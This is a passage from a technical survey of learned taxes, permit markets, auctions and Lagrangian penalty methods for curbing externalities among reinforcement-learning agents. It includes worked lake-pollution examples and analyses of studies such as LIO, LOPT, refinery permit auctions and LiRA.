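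In one episode of the five-agent game, two agents collected apples throughout and paid heavy taxes. Two others split their time, paying taxes when they harvested and receiving allowances when they cleaned the river. The fifth cleaned throughout and relied on large allowances. The planner therefore taxed the activity that harmed other agents and subsidized the one that helped them.

### Does the formula measure the harm?

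Hua and colleagues argue that the planner learns an approximation of the optimal Pigouvian tax. They define agent i's externality as

Eᵢ = Q(a*) − Q(a*₋ᵢ, aᵢ)

Here Q is the total discounted reward of all the agents and a* is the best joint action. The second term replaces agent i's part of a* with the action it actually takes, so Eᵢ is the welfare lost when agent i departs from the best plan while everyone else follows it. The agent's new reward is rᵢ + Eᵢ.

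The sign is wrong, and Eᵢ has to be subtracted. Eᵢ can't be negative, because no joint action does better than a*, so adding it rewards the agent for lowering welfare.

Reversing the sign is not enough, because Eᵢ also subtracts the agent's own gain from the harm it does to others. In one prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting against a cooperator takes 3 from the other player and gives the defector 2 more, so the total falls from 6 to 5 and Eᵢ is 1.

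| Payoff against a cooperator | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | 3 | 5 |
| Welfare shortfall added, as printed | 3 | 6 |
| Welfare shortfall subtracted | 3 | 4 |
| Harm to the other player subtracted | 3 | 2 |

Only the last version, which is the corrective charge, deters defection. Suppose an agent gains g from an action that harms the others by h. The shortfall is h − g, and charging the agent that amount leaves it a net gain of g − (h − g) = 2g − h. This deters the action only if the harm is more than twice the gain. A charge of h deters the action whenever h is greater than g, which is exactly when the action lowers welfare. In the prisoner's dilemma used to analyse LIO, g is 1 and h is 2, so subtracting the shortfall would leave the agent indifferent.

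The same error leads to too much pollution in the lake example, even if Q includes the harm to the lake's users. Subtracting the shortfall makes each factory count its own benefit twice, once in its reward and once in the welfare total. With the other factory held at its best level, agent 1 stops where 2(12 − x₁) = x₁ + 2, at 7.33 instead of 5, and agent 2 stops at 4.33 instead of 2. Welfare at these levels is 22.7, compared with 39 at the best outcome.

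The appendix to *LOPT* gives the charge the right sign but the wrong size. To prove that percentage taxes can reproduce the formula, it sets the tax rate at Eᵢ/rᵢ, which deducts Eᵢ from the agent's reward. The proof that a welfare-maximising planner will learn an equivalent charge requires that, after the charge, a harmful departure from the best plan leaves the agent with less reward than following it. This condition fails in the game above, where the agent gets 4 by departing and 3 by following the plan. Hua and colleagues also present a prisoner's dilemma in which their charge makes cooperation the dominant strategy. With the sign reversed, this can happen only if the harm from defecting against a cooperator is more than twice the gain.

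These errors don't undermine the experimental results, because the trained planner never calculates Eᵢ, which would require knowing a*. It adjusts the tax rates and shares in whatever direction raises the total reward. The results show that such a planner can find transfers that work, but they don't show that an agent's tax equals the harm it does.

In Escape Room, every Eᵢ is zero when everyone follows the best plan, so the formula would neither tax nor pay anyone. The trained planner, however, kept taxing the agent that left and paying the agent at the lever. With its sign corrected, the formula would work by threatening to charge agents that depart from the plan. If the agent needed at the lever stayed put while the other walked to the door, the total for that step would fall from 9 to −1, and the charge would be 10. LOPT can't collect 10 from an agent that earned nothing, so it has to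 reward that agent for pulling the lever.

### Learned prices in a fishery

In *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets*, Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) trained a planner to set fish prices. In their simulation, eight fishers decide how much effort to put into catching each of four kinds of fish. As a stock shrinks, the catch per unit of effort falls, and how fast the stock regrows depends on how many fish remain. New buyers arrive at every step with random budgets and preferences.

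The planner's reward combines the fishers' revenue, the buyers' utility, fairness and a penalty for the stock that is furthest below its natural level. The fishers see only past prices, their own effort and their own revenue. The planner and the fishers learn at the same time, by ordinary reinforcement learning. The baseline is market equilibrium prices, at which buyers spend their whole budgets and the entire catch is sold. A government could implement the planner's prices by taxing or subsidising the difference from the market price.

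| | Market prices | Planner, all goals weighted equally | Planner, sustainability only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock shortfall, main setting | 34% | 28.5% | 26% |
| Stock shortfall, scarce fish | 97.3% | 82.1% | 63.3% |
| Episodes ending in depletion, scarce fish | 9.79% | 4.59% | 2.24% |
| Change in fishers' welfare, main setting | – | −7.4% | −31.4% |
| Change in buyers' welfare, main setting | – | −7.0% | +1.2% |

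The planner's prices made depletion less common, but where fish were scarce, even the version that aimed only for sustainability left stocks 63% below their natural level. When all goals were weighted equally, about 14% of the catch also went unsold.

The equal-weight prices differed from market prices by an average of 170% to 437%, depending on the fish. When Danassis and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the market price, the difference fell to 17–20%. They suggest that small adjustments like this are more realistic to adopt. However, with the penalty, the average stock was 33.6% below its natural level, hardly better than the 34% under market prices.

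This design does not tie the price to the marginal damage. The designer chooses how much weight to give the stock, and the planner finds prices that suit that weight. If the weight understates how much a lost fish reduces future catches, the price will be too low.

### Payments for cleaner behaviour

In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026), the party that suffers the pollution pays the polluter to reduce it. The theory describes a planner, called the principal, and one agent, both of which learn. For each action in each state, the principal first finds the smallest payment that makes the agent choose that action. If the agent expects a future return of 10 from a polluting action and 7 from a clean one, the smallest payment for the clean action is 3. The principal doesn't see these values, so it offers a payment for a batch of episodes, checks how often the agent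 takes the action, and halves the range of possible payments each time. It then uses reinforcement learning to decide which actions are worth paying for.

Helou proves that the average welfare lost per episode shrinks towards zero. Helou assumes that the agent learns well enough that its own average loss also shrinks towards zero, whatever payments it faces, and that every state comes up often enough in each batch to be tested.

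The accompanying simulation is much simpler and does not use this procedure. One agent travels along a line towards a goal and can take a fast step that pollutes heavily, a slow step that pollutes moderately, or a costly detour that removes pollution. The pollution accumulates and harms the principal at every step and again at the end. Without a subsidy, the agent mostly took the fast step. Helou then added a fixed subsidy for the detour, set by hand to cover the agent's cost. The agent began taking detours early in the episode, average welfare rose and final pollution fell. This shows that a rough, constant subsidy can reduce lasting harm, but it is not evidence about learned charges.

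### Taxes trained on predicted equilibria

A planner does not have to wait for agents to learn if it can predict the equilibrium they will reach. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, trained one neural network to set taxes for a family of games. The network takes a game's payoff table and outputs a tax for each player at each joint action. A second network, trained beforehand, predicts the equilibrium of the taxed game. The training signal passes back through this second network to the first, much as it passes through the agents' learning steps in LIO.

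The network predicts a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator recommends an action to each player and no player gains much by ignoring the recommendation. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players must decide whether to follow the mediator before they hear the recommendation. Games can have many such equilibria, so the network predicts the most random one to give the planner a single outcome.

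In one test by Thoma and colleagues, two players each send a job, typically about one unit of time long, to one of up to twelve machines. If both choose the same machine, the jobs run in random order, so each player delays the other by half the length of its own job on average. That delay is the externality, and a corrective charge would equal it. Thoma and colleagues instead trained the planner to make the last machine finish sooner while keeping taxes small.

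| Type of equilibrium | Change in finishing time, predicted equilibrium | Change in finishing time, computed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | −0.339 (no harm in 88% of games) | −0.096 (no harm in 57%) |
| Coarse correlated | −0.211 (no harm in 99%) | −0.050 (no harm in 84%) |

When Thoma and colleagues replaced the predictions with equilibria computed by a standard solver, only about a quarter of the improvement remained. For correlated equilibria, the taxes worsened the finishing time in 43% of games. They saw a similar drop in another task and suggest that the tax network may be exploiting errors in the prediction network. They propose continuing to train the prediction network on the games the tax network produces.

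### What the planners observed and whom they were tested on

| Method | What the planner observes | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| LIO | Others' actions, and their policy parameters or a model of them | Training partners, plus three scripted agents |
| MetaGrad | Full state, all actions, and agents' policy parameters and gradients | Training partners |
| LOPT | Full state, all actions and all rewards | Training partners |
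| Learned fish prices | All fishing effort, stocks, buyers' budgets and preferences | Training partners, some with noisy effort |
| Fixed pollution subsidy | Nothing, since the designer sets it by hand | One learning agent |
| Deep incentive design | The full payoff table | New games, with equilibria in place of learning agents |

Most of these planners need more information than the difference charge, which requires only the harm function and the agents' actions. LOPT uses every agent's reward, and deep incentive design requires what every agent would earn under every combination of actions. MetaGrad needs access to the agents' internal workings, although Yang, Wang and colleagues note that a planner could instead fit a model to the agents' observed behaviour. A version of LIO that did this still solved Escape Room, but more slowly.

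Some of this information can be rough. When Danassis and colleagues replaced the buyers' exact preferences with ten broad categories, fishers' and buyers' welfare fell by a few more percentage points, while fish stocks improved. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design via Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences* (2024) simulates three polluters along a river. The designer doesn't even know their payoffs but can adjust seven parameters that affect them. An algorithm that tries random variations of these parameters steered the polluters to the social optimum.

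Testing on unfamiliar agents matters because a planner can adapt to the habits of the agents it trains with. The best evidence comes from LIO, although the test measured only the payments, not whether a new agent would learn from them. At several points in training, Yang, Li and colleagues paired the apple-collecting agent in Cleanup with three scripted agents. One cleaned the river, one fired its cleaning beam but missed the waste, and one moved around without cleaning.

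Up to episode 35,000, the collector paid the successful cleaner much more than the one that missed. After episode 40,000, it also paid for misses. By then its training partner almost always hit the waste, so the collector may have stopped distinguishing hits from misses because it no longer had to. In Escape Room, where the agents kept taking more random actions throughout training, the payments for pulling the lever stayed accurate.

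## Quotas and tradable permits

A planner can limit the amount of a harmful activity instead of putting a price on it. A cap limits the total harmful activity of all agents. A quota is one agent's fixed share of the cap, and a permit is a share that agents can trade. An agent with four permits can carry out four units of the activity, or sell one permit and carry out three.

### Dividing a cap of 7

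Suppose the planner in the lake example caps total activity at the best level, 7, and gives each factory a quota of 3.5. Both factories use their whole quota, since one more unit would still be worth 8.5 to agent 1 and 5.5 to agent 2. Their benefits are 35.875 and 25.375, harm is 24.5, and welfare is 36.75. Harm is the same as in the best outcome, but welfare is 2.25 lower because the equal quotas split the activity badly.

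If the shares are tradable, both agents gain when agent 2 sells a permit for anything between 5.5 and 8.5. They go on trading until their marginal benefits are equal. After t permits change hands, this means

12 − (3.5 + t) = 9 − (3.5 − t)

so t = 1.5. Agent 1 then runs at 5 and agent 2 at 2, and a further unit is worth 7 to each of them, which is also the market price. Agent 1 pays 10.5 for permits that add 11.625 to its benefits, and agent 2 receives 10.5 for permits that were worth 9.375 to it. Each is 1.125 better off, and welfare is back at 39.

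| Who starts with the 7 permits | Welfare without trade | Welfare with trade | Agent 1 ends with | Agent 2 ends with | Planner collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half each | 36.75 | 39 | 37 | 26.5 | 0 |
| Agent 1 | 35 | 39 | 61.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 14 | 39 | 12.5 | 51 | 0 |
| The planner, who sells them at 7 | – | 39 | 12.5 | 2 | 49 |

When permits trade at a price of 7, the starting allocation changes who gets the money but not what the factories do. If the planner sells the permits, the agents pay the same amount as they would under a charge of 7 per unit.

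Choosing the right cap takes the same knowledge as choosing the right price, but the planner doesn't need to know how to divide the cap among the agents. The planner can also learn about the agents' benefits from the permit price. Under a cap of 10, permits would trade at 5.5 while the marginal damage would be 10, so a planner who knew the harm function could see that the cap was too loose. The best cap also stays at 7 if the factories suffer the harm themselves, whereas the right charge falls to 3.5. Whether a wrong price or a wrong cap causes a larger loss is a separate question.

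### Coase and Dales

Coase (1960) objected in *The Problem of Social Cost* that Pigou's approach treats harm as something one side does to the other. Protecting the neighbours from a factory's smoke harms the factory, so Coase asked which of the two harms to allow.

In Coase's main example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, keeping that steer costs him $3. If it doesn't, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to give the steer up, so keeping it means forgoing $3. In both cases the rancher keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him, so the law affects who pays but not the size of the herd.

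By bargaining, the rancher and the farmer can also find cheaper ways to avoid the harm than reducing the herd. If a strip of land earns the farmer $2 and the cattle do $3 of damage there, both gain when the rancher pays the farmer to leave it unplanted. A planner who only charged the rancher for damaged crops would miss this option.

The result requires clear initial rights, since nobody can sell a right they don't have. It also requires trade to cost nothing, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find each other, negotiate, write contracts and check that everyone keeps to them. When this costs more than the trade would gain, the initial rights determine the outcome. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) describes the bargaining story as little more than a convenient fiction, which Coase used to show that the Pigouvian account was equally fictional. Coase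 did not intend it as the theorem that now carries his name.

Thousands of residents around a real lake would have to bargain with the factories, and each would prefer to let the others pay. In *Pollution, Property and Prices* (1968), the Canadian economist John Dales proposed that the government set the total amount of pollution and issue transferable rights to it. Only the polluters then trade, and the people harmed don't have to bargain.

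### Where trading falls short

At equal quotas, a permit is worth 3 more to agent 1 than to agent 2, so even a modest trading cost of 3 per permit would stop all trade and leave welfare at 36.75.

Trade also works less well when one agent can influence the price. If agent 2 owns all seven permits and sets the price, it does best by charging about 8.67. Agent 1 then buys only 3.33 permits, and welfare is 36.2. If each agent starts with half the permits, agent 2 charges 7.5 and sells one permit, and welfare is 38.75. Models of permit markets often rule out this influence. For example, *Mean-Field Model for Pollution Abatement via Cap and Trade Mechanism* (Bonesini and Lanaro, 2026) assumes that no company is large enough to affect the price. That assumption is hard to defend with two or five learning agents in one environment.

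A permit must also cover the same amount of harm wherever an agent uses it. Suppose agent 1's factory is next to the beach, so each unit of its waste counts double and the harm is (2x₁ + x₂)²/2. The best levels are now 1 and 3.5, with welfare of 21.75. If the planner gives each agent that many ordinary permits, agent 1 buys 2.75 of agent 2's because it still values activity more. Harm then more than doubles, and welfare falls to 10.4. The planner can fix this by issuing 5.5 permits and requiring agent 1 to use two for each unit. Permits then trade at a price of 5.5, and the agents settle at 1 and 3.5.

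Timing causes a similar problem. If the planner issues seven permits at each step and agents can save them, they might discharge nothing in one step and 14 units in the next. The harm over the two steps would be 98 instead of 49. Making permits expire after each step prevents this, but agents then can't save them for a time when the activity is worth more.

Both problems arise in Harvest, where the harm from taking an apple depends on how many other apples are nearby. Agents could stay within a cap on the total number of apples and still strip one patch after another. A workable scheme would need a separate cap for each patch or require more permits for an apple with few neighbours.

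### Two refineries at a permit auction

Ng and colleagues give an example in which two oil refineries earn 20 cents per litre of fuel and can each make up to 100 million litres a day. When refinery 1 makes y million litres, it emits

y³/5 − 12y² + 200y + 888

tons of greenhouse gas. Refinery 2 emits twice as much for the same output.

With no price on emissions, both refineries run at full capacity and together emit 302,664 tons a day. At a charge of $190 per ton, refinery 1 cuts its output to 62.7 million litres and refinery 2 to 50.7 million. Ng and colleagues report resulting emissions of 28,682 tons, although their formula gives about 28,040. Either way, emissions fall by more than 90%.

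Setting that charge requires an estimate of the harm from a ton of gas. Ng and colleagues therefore consider capping emissions at 15,000 tons a day and setting the price by auction. The planner sells the permits in five lots of 3,000 tons. Each lot goes through a second-price auction, in which the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. Ng and colleagues first assume that each refinery bids the full profit it could make from the extra fuel.

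| Lot | Worth to refinery 1 | Worth to refinery 2 | Winner | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8.4m | $6.1m | Refinery 1 | $6.1m |
| 2 | $1.6m | $6.1m | Refinery 2 | $1.6m |
| 3 | $1.6m | $2.4m | Refinery 2 | $1.6m |
| 4 | $1.6m | $0.9m | Refinery 1 | $0.9m |
| 5 | $1.0m | $0.9m | Refinery 1 | $0.9m |

Refinery 1 ends up with 9,000 permits and refinery 2 with 6,000. This is the most productive way to divide the five lots, and it yields about 97 million litres of fuel. The sale raises $11.2 million, or roughly $750 per permit. Refinery 1 is cleaner but earns less than refinery 2, $3.1 million against $5.3 million, because it paid so much for the first lot. If refinery 2 had won that lot, it would have valued the next one at only $2.4 million.

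Ng and colleagues then replaced these bidders with two Q-learning agents. The agents observed how many permits each refinery had won and could bid up to $8.4 million in steps of $50,000. The three experiments differed only in the reward.

| Reward | Average permit price | Refineries' profits |
|---|---|---|
| None (full-value bids) | about $750 | $3.1m and $5.3m |
| Own profit | about $100 | about $9m each |
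| Joint profit | $0 | $19.5m together |
| Own profit minus the rival's | around $550, oscillating | $1.6m and $0 in one sample auction |

Agents with the joint reward learned to take turns. Both refineries bid zero for the first lot, and a random draw decided the winner. The winner bid zero again on the second lot so that the other refinery could have it. Refinery 2 then won the third lot and refinery 1 the last two, all at a price of zero. They could communicate only through their permit holdings, which both could see.

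The cap held despite the collusion. The refineries divided the permits 9,000 to 6,000 and made the same amount of fuel as under full-value bidding. The seller lost the whole $11.2 million, but that is only a transfer. The more lasting damage is that the price is now misleading. The right to emit another ton at this cap is worth roughly $320 to the refineries, so a planner would be badly wrong to infer from the zero price that the cap was too loose.

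Rivalry kept the price up but wasted permits. In the sample auction, ties happened to be broken in refinery 1's favour, and it won every lot. It paid $3.4 million for the last one, which was worth only $0.6 million to it, because losing would have given its rival a larger gain. Total output was 62 million litres, a third less than under collusion, for the same emissions.

### Did the bidders collude?

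A joint reward makes two bidders act like a single owner, so that experiment shows how easily agents can coordinate but not whether selfish agents would. The experiment with individual rewards is more informative, but part of the fall from $750 to $100 would happen without collusion. A selfish bidder that looks ahead bids less than full value, because a rival that wins now will want the later lots less. If each refinery bids exactly what winning is worth to it, working backwards from the last lot gives an average price of about $220. The learned price was less than half of this, which could reflect tacit cooperation or incomplete learning. Ng and colleagues used the same random seed throughout, so the result may also be particular to that run.

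Economists have had the same debate about algorithms that set prices. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, start from well-known simulations in which competing Q-learning sellers typically captured about 70% of the extra profit they could have earned by acting as a monopoly. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, cites work in which such sellers did not collude if they tried random prices often enough. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives a lower bound on the probability that sellers who experiment only a limited amount end up with prices above the competitive level. A designer who sees suspiciously low permit prices could therefore start by making the agents explore more.

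Nisan and Zerah prove that a broad class of learners cannot sustain high prices in the same kind of market. These agents learn to almost never choose an action that has done worse than some alternative in nearly every round so far. Two such sellers end up very close to the competitive price. Q-learners are not in this class because they count future rewards, so they can learn that cutting the price today leads to lower profits later.

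This guarantee does not apply to the refinery auction. The proof eliminates actions that do strictly worse than another action whatever the rival does. It does not eliminate a bid of zero, because when the rival bids more than the lot is worth, a zero bid and a full-value bid both earn nothing. Agents in this class also can't accept a loss now for a gain later, which a permit trader must do when it saves permits.

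Ng and colleagues describe a different payment rule that does resist collusion. An agent that reports its values truthfully is guaranteed a certain expected payoff whatever the others do, and these guaranteed payoffs add up to the most that all the agents together can earn. Colluders could therefore gain only at the expense of the other agents, whose payoffs are also guaranteed. All payments pass between the agents, so a seller of permits would have to be one of them. The planner must also estimate every agent's values.

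### Permit markets with learning firms

*Carbon Market Simulation with Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents an early simulation of a whole carbon market. Five firms move around a grid and can produce goods, invest in cleaner technology, build green energy projects, and post offers to buy or sell carbon credits. At the start of each period, a government agent decides how many credits to release and how to divide them. The firms and the government agent all learn by reinforcement learning. The researchers compared the learned allocation with fixed rules based on firms' past emissions, emissions per unit of output, or size.

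The government's reward was productivity times equality, reduced only by emissions in excess of the firms' credits. Under the learned policy, firms built more green projects and had fewer excess emissions than under the size-based rules, but they produced more and had higher total emissions. A planner that can issue credits can lower the excess by issuing more of them, so its reward should count all the harm.

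In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Greenhouse Gas Offset Credit Markets*, Welsh, Grover and Jaimungal (2026) model firms that have already exceeded their emissions limits. A firm pays $50 for each excess ton it doesn't cover with an offset credit. It can buy credits or earn them by funding a project that removes or prevents emissions, which resembles cleaning the river in Cleanup. Each firm chooses how fast to trade and the probability that it funds a project. The learning method, Nash-DQN, approximates each firm's long-run reward with a function simple enough that the equilibrium can be calculated directly.

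| | Four firms | Eight firms |
|---|---|---|
| Excess emissions over two periods | 200 tons | 400 tons |
| Credits generated, on average | 72.7 | 252.1 |
| Share offset | 36.3% | 63% |
| Firms' reported savings against paying every penalty | 15–23% | 13–44% |

The savings are doubtful, because generating a credit costs $50, the same as the penalty it avoids. The smallest of the four firms, for example, generated 24 credits for $1,200, bought almost none and was still about 26 short, which adds about $1,300 in penalties. Its total should be about $2,500, as much as if it had done nothing, but its reported cost is $1,932. This is probably because the reward formula counts a credit from the first period against the penalties of both periods. If so, the value of generating credits was also too high in the model, and the shares offset may be too high as well.

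In Welsh and colleagues' experiment, the credit price follows a random path that drops when firms generate credits and returns to $50 at each deadline. Because the firms' offers don't set the price, the experiment can't show whether learning agents would collude or try to corner the market.

*EU-ETS under attack?* (Gonzalez-Ruiz, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when polluting agents no longer bear the cost of their permits. It models an Italian proposal to compensate gas-fired power plants for the cost of their EU emission permits and recover the money through consumers' bills. Agents representing sixteen power companies and a policymaker learn in a simulated electricity market that runs from 2025 to 2040, while the carbon price rises along a fixed path from €70 to €150 per ton. The researchers trained the agents separately for each scenario and then ran 1,000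 simulations.

| Public support for renewables and storage | Change in system cost | Change in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond payments for reliable capacity | −11.9% | +56.9% |
| Low | −10.7% | +35.1% |
| Medium | −8.8% | +24.6% |
| High | −10.6% | +8.2% |

Someone still paid for every permit, but the cost no longer affected the gas plants' bids, so the companies had less reason to build solar power and storage. Most of the savings came early, and in the later years of the simulation costs were only 2–8% lower than with the full carbon price. The model holds the permit price path fixed, so it leaves out how Italy's extra demand for permits would raise the European price under a binding cap.

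### What the designer has to build

A permit scheme needs a ledger of what each agent holds. At every step, an agent's balance changes by

permits received + permits bought − permits sold − permits used

so the designer must be able to measure each agent's harmful activity. Agents should see their own balance, because otherwise they can't learn to act differently when they are running out. Showing them everyone else's balance is riskier, since the refineries used that information to take turns.

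Agents also need an action for trading, which can be a bid in an auction, an offer that stays open for several steps, or a quantity to buy or sell at the current price. Each option makes the learning problem larger, and an agent has to learn what permits are worth and how the others trade. Fixed quotas avoid this, which may justify the welfare lost by not trading when the agents are similar.

The penalty for exceeding one's permits has to be higher than the permit price. With a cap of 7 in the lake example, a penalty of 5 per missing permit would lead the factories to run at 7 and 4, because no agent pays more for a permit than the penalty it avoids, and the cap would work like a charge of 5. But Wang and colleagues note that a very high penalty made firms so intent on avoiding any excess that both production and trade fell. A designer who controls the environment can instead block the harmful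 action when an agent has no permits left, or use a multiplier that raises the penalty until total activity fits the cap.

Permit schemes also need a rule against hoarding, because an agent may buy permits and leave them unused, either to keep them from a rival or to sell them later at a higher price. Wang and colleagues reset the firms' credits after every period, so hoarding has no benefit beyond that period. Bonesini and Lanaro instead subtract a penalty proportional to the square of the final balance. This discourages firms from accumulating permits, but it penalises a surplus of three permits as heavily as a shortfall of three.

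Finally, the designer has to decide who gets the permits at the start. Equal shares are simple, and an auction gives the planner the revenue, at least if the bidders compete. Basing shares on past activity can undermine the scheme when agents learn over many periods. If each unit of pollution now earns half a permit in the next period, and permits sell for 7, each unit brings in an extra 3.5. Agents that look ahead will learn to pollute more while the planner is still measuring their activity.

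## A shared harm budget enforced by a learned penalty

A designer can enforce a cap on shared harm without running a permit market by having the training algorithm learn a penalty per unit of harm. The algorithm applies this penalty to every agent, raising it while harm exceeds the cap and lowering it when harm is below the cap. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this penalty, called the multiplier, as "a learned price of constraint violation".

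### Constrained Markov games

A constrained Markov game is a Markov game with a shared cost c(s, a), which depends on the state and the joint action, and a budget d. The agents' policies must together satisfy

C = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ d

Each agent's options therefore depend on what the others do. In a generalized Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its own policy in a way that keeps the shared cost within the budget. There are often many such equilibria. In the lake example with a cap of 7, every split of the 7 units is an equilibrium, because each factory could gain only by expanding, which would exceed the cap, so the cap fixes the total without determining which factories cut back.

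The budget limits an average, so single episodes can exceed it. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) distinguishes such limits from safety limits that must hold at every step, and describes average limits as suitable for resources that tolerate brief spikes. An average limit is a poor safeguard for a fishery that one bad season can empty.

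### How the multiplier finds the price

The standard method replaces the cap with a penalty, λ, and repeats three steps:

1. The agents train for a while on the penalised reward rᵢ − λc.
2. The algorithm measures the average shared cost, Ĉ.
3. It updates the multiplier to λ + β(Ĉ − d), or to zero if that is negative. The step size β is a small positive number.

In the lake example, let the shared cost be total activity X and the budget be 7. Agent 1 then chooses 12 − λ and agent 2 chooses 9 − λ. If β = 0.1 and the agents settle on their new choices after each change in λ, the updates are as follows.

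| Updates so far | Multiplier λ | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 10.6 | 7.6 | 18.2 |
| 2 | 2.52 | 9.48 | 6.48 | 15.96 |
| 3 | 3.42 | 8.58 | 5.58 | 14.17 |
| 10 | 6.25 | 5.75 | 2.75 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 6.92 | 5.08 | 2.08 | 7.16 |
| Limit | 7 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The multiplier settles at 7, the right charge per unit, although the algorithm measures only the total and never learns the agents' benefits or the harm function. *Coordinated Online Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Coupled Constraints* (Tampubolon and Boche, 2020) proves a similar result for selfish learners with noisy feedback. A price based only on each resource's overload leads them to a generalized Nash equilibrium within the limits, but the proof does not guarantee high welfare.

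The designer still has to choose the cap. A cap of 10, for example, would lower welfare to 32.25. The designer can check the cap by setting the budget in units of harm. If the budget is 24.5, the harm at the best outcome, the multiplier settles at 1, so each agent's penalty equals the harm it adds for the people around the lake. The cap is too loose if the multiplier settles below 1 and too tight if it settles above 1.

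Real learners may not fully adjust before the multiplier's next update, so the multiplier can overshoot. Suppose the factories move only a tenth of the way towards their new best levels between updates. The multiplier keeps rising while the total is above 7, reaches about 11.8, and pushes the total down to about 3.2 before activity recovers. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) attribute the overshoot to the multiplier adding up past violations. They add one term for the current violation and another for how fast the cost is changing. In the lake example, adding the current excess to the penalty with a weight of 1 is enough to keep the total from falling below about 6.9.

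*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compared the simpler and more elaborate rules on eight single-agent tasks, each with two budgets, and found neither consistently better. Performance was highly sensitive to the multiplier, and the better rule depended strongly on the budget. A designer should therefore test several budgets before relying on either rule.

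### When no price enforces the cap

In some multi-agent games, no multiplier produces the right behaviour. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two agents share a reward and each chooses option 1 or option 2. The reward is 3 if both choose option 1, 4 if both choose option 2, and 2 if they differ. The shared harm is 1 if both choose option 2 and 0 otherwise, and its average must not exceed ½.

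If the agents choose independently, the best they can do within the cap is pick option 2 about 71% of the time, which earns 3.09. A multiplier below 1 makes both choose option 2 every time, which breaks the cap. Above 1, both always choose option 1 and earn 3. At exactly 1, these two policies are equally good and both beat the 71% mixture, so the algorithm may return the one that breaks the cap. During training, the multiplier can hover around 1 while the agents switch between the two policies. The average cost then looks acceptable, but the final policy may cost twice the budget.

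A single agent controlling both choices would not have this problem, because it could toss one coin to decide both, earning 3.5 with a harm of ½. Alatur and colleagues instead propose an algorithm that starts from a policy within the cap and improves one agent at a time.

### Dividing the penalty

The usual method gives every agent the same multiplier. The mathematician J. B. Rosen showed in 1965 that the multipliers can differ between agents in fixed ratios, and that each set of ratios gives its own equilibrium. *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (2017) describes the choice of ratios as a way to divide the burden of meeting the constraint, which is usually divided equally. *Broadcast Channel Games* (2013) weights penalty rates in this way for transmitters that share a power limit.

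Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, train the weights as well. In their method, LiRA, agent i has a responsibility share ρᵢ, the shares add up to 1, and the agent's training reward is

rᵢ − Nλρᵢc

where N is the number of agents. Equal shares of 1/N give back the ordinary penalty λc. The multiplier still responds to the total cost, so changing the shares moves the burden between agents while the multiplier goes on enforcing the cap.

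Their Theorem 1 describes what the shares do once learning has finished. It says that each set of positive shares selects exactly one equilibrium, which changes smoothly with the shares, and that every binding cost stays exactly at its budget. If welfare is changing at all as the shares change, some small adjustment will raise it at no extra shared cost. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Each agent's return is a concave function of its own policy, the shared costs are convex, and some joint policy keeps every cost strictly below its budget.
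- The agents' incentives satisfy a condition called strong monotonicity, which rules out more than one equilibrium for the same shares.
- The same constraints bind throughout, with positive multipliers, and none of them duplicates another.

### Are unequal shares better?

The theorem does not say that equal shares can be improved, and in the lake example they cannot. With shares ρ₁ and ρ₂, agent 1 settles at 12 − 14ρ₁ and agent 2 at 9 − 14ρ₂. The total is 7 whatever the shares, and welfare is

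88 − 98(ρ₁² + ρ₂²)

Welfare is highest at equal shares, where it is 39. Shares of 0.6 and 0.4 give activity levels of 3.6 and 3.4 and welfare of 37.04. Cao and colleagues have an example of the same form in their appendix, and they find that equal shares are best whenever welfare weights all agents equally. All four of their experiments use equal weights.

They argue that uniform penalties fail to account for differences in what agents give up. But a common price already reflects those differences, as in a permit market, because each agent compares the price with its own loss. If each agent's reward depends only on its own behaviour and the first assumption above holds, equal shares are best however much the agents differ.

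Amaya-Corredor and colleagues study this kind of setting with agents that schedule electricity use under a common grid limit. Each agent learns a policy that takes the multiplier as an input. During operation, neighbouring agents exchange their multiplier values until they roughly agree on a single price. With this exchange, the agents met both the limit and the demand, at a cost within 0.2% of a centrally coordinated solution. When the exchange was removed, they met the limit only by postponing demand indefinitely. The researchers ran the method with up to 1,000 agents.

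Unequal shares can help if one agent's behaviour affects another's reward. Suppose each unit of agent 1's activity also reduces agent 2's reward by one point. The best split of 7 units is then 4.5 and 2.5, and shares of about 0.54 and 0.46 produce it. The gain over equal shares is only 0.25, and a corrective charge on agent 1 would produce the same split directly. In a second example from the appendix, with two constraints, agent 1 should bear three quarters of one penalty and a quarter of the other, which raises welfare from −0.5 to −0.375.

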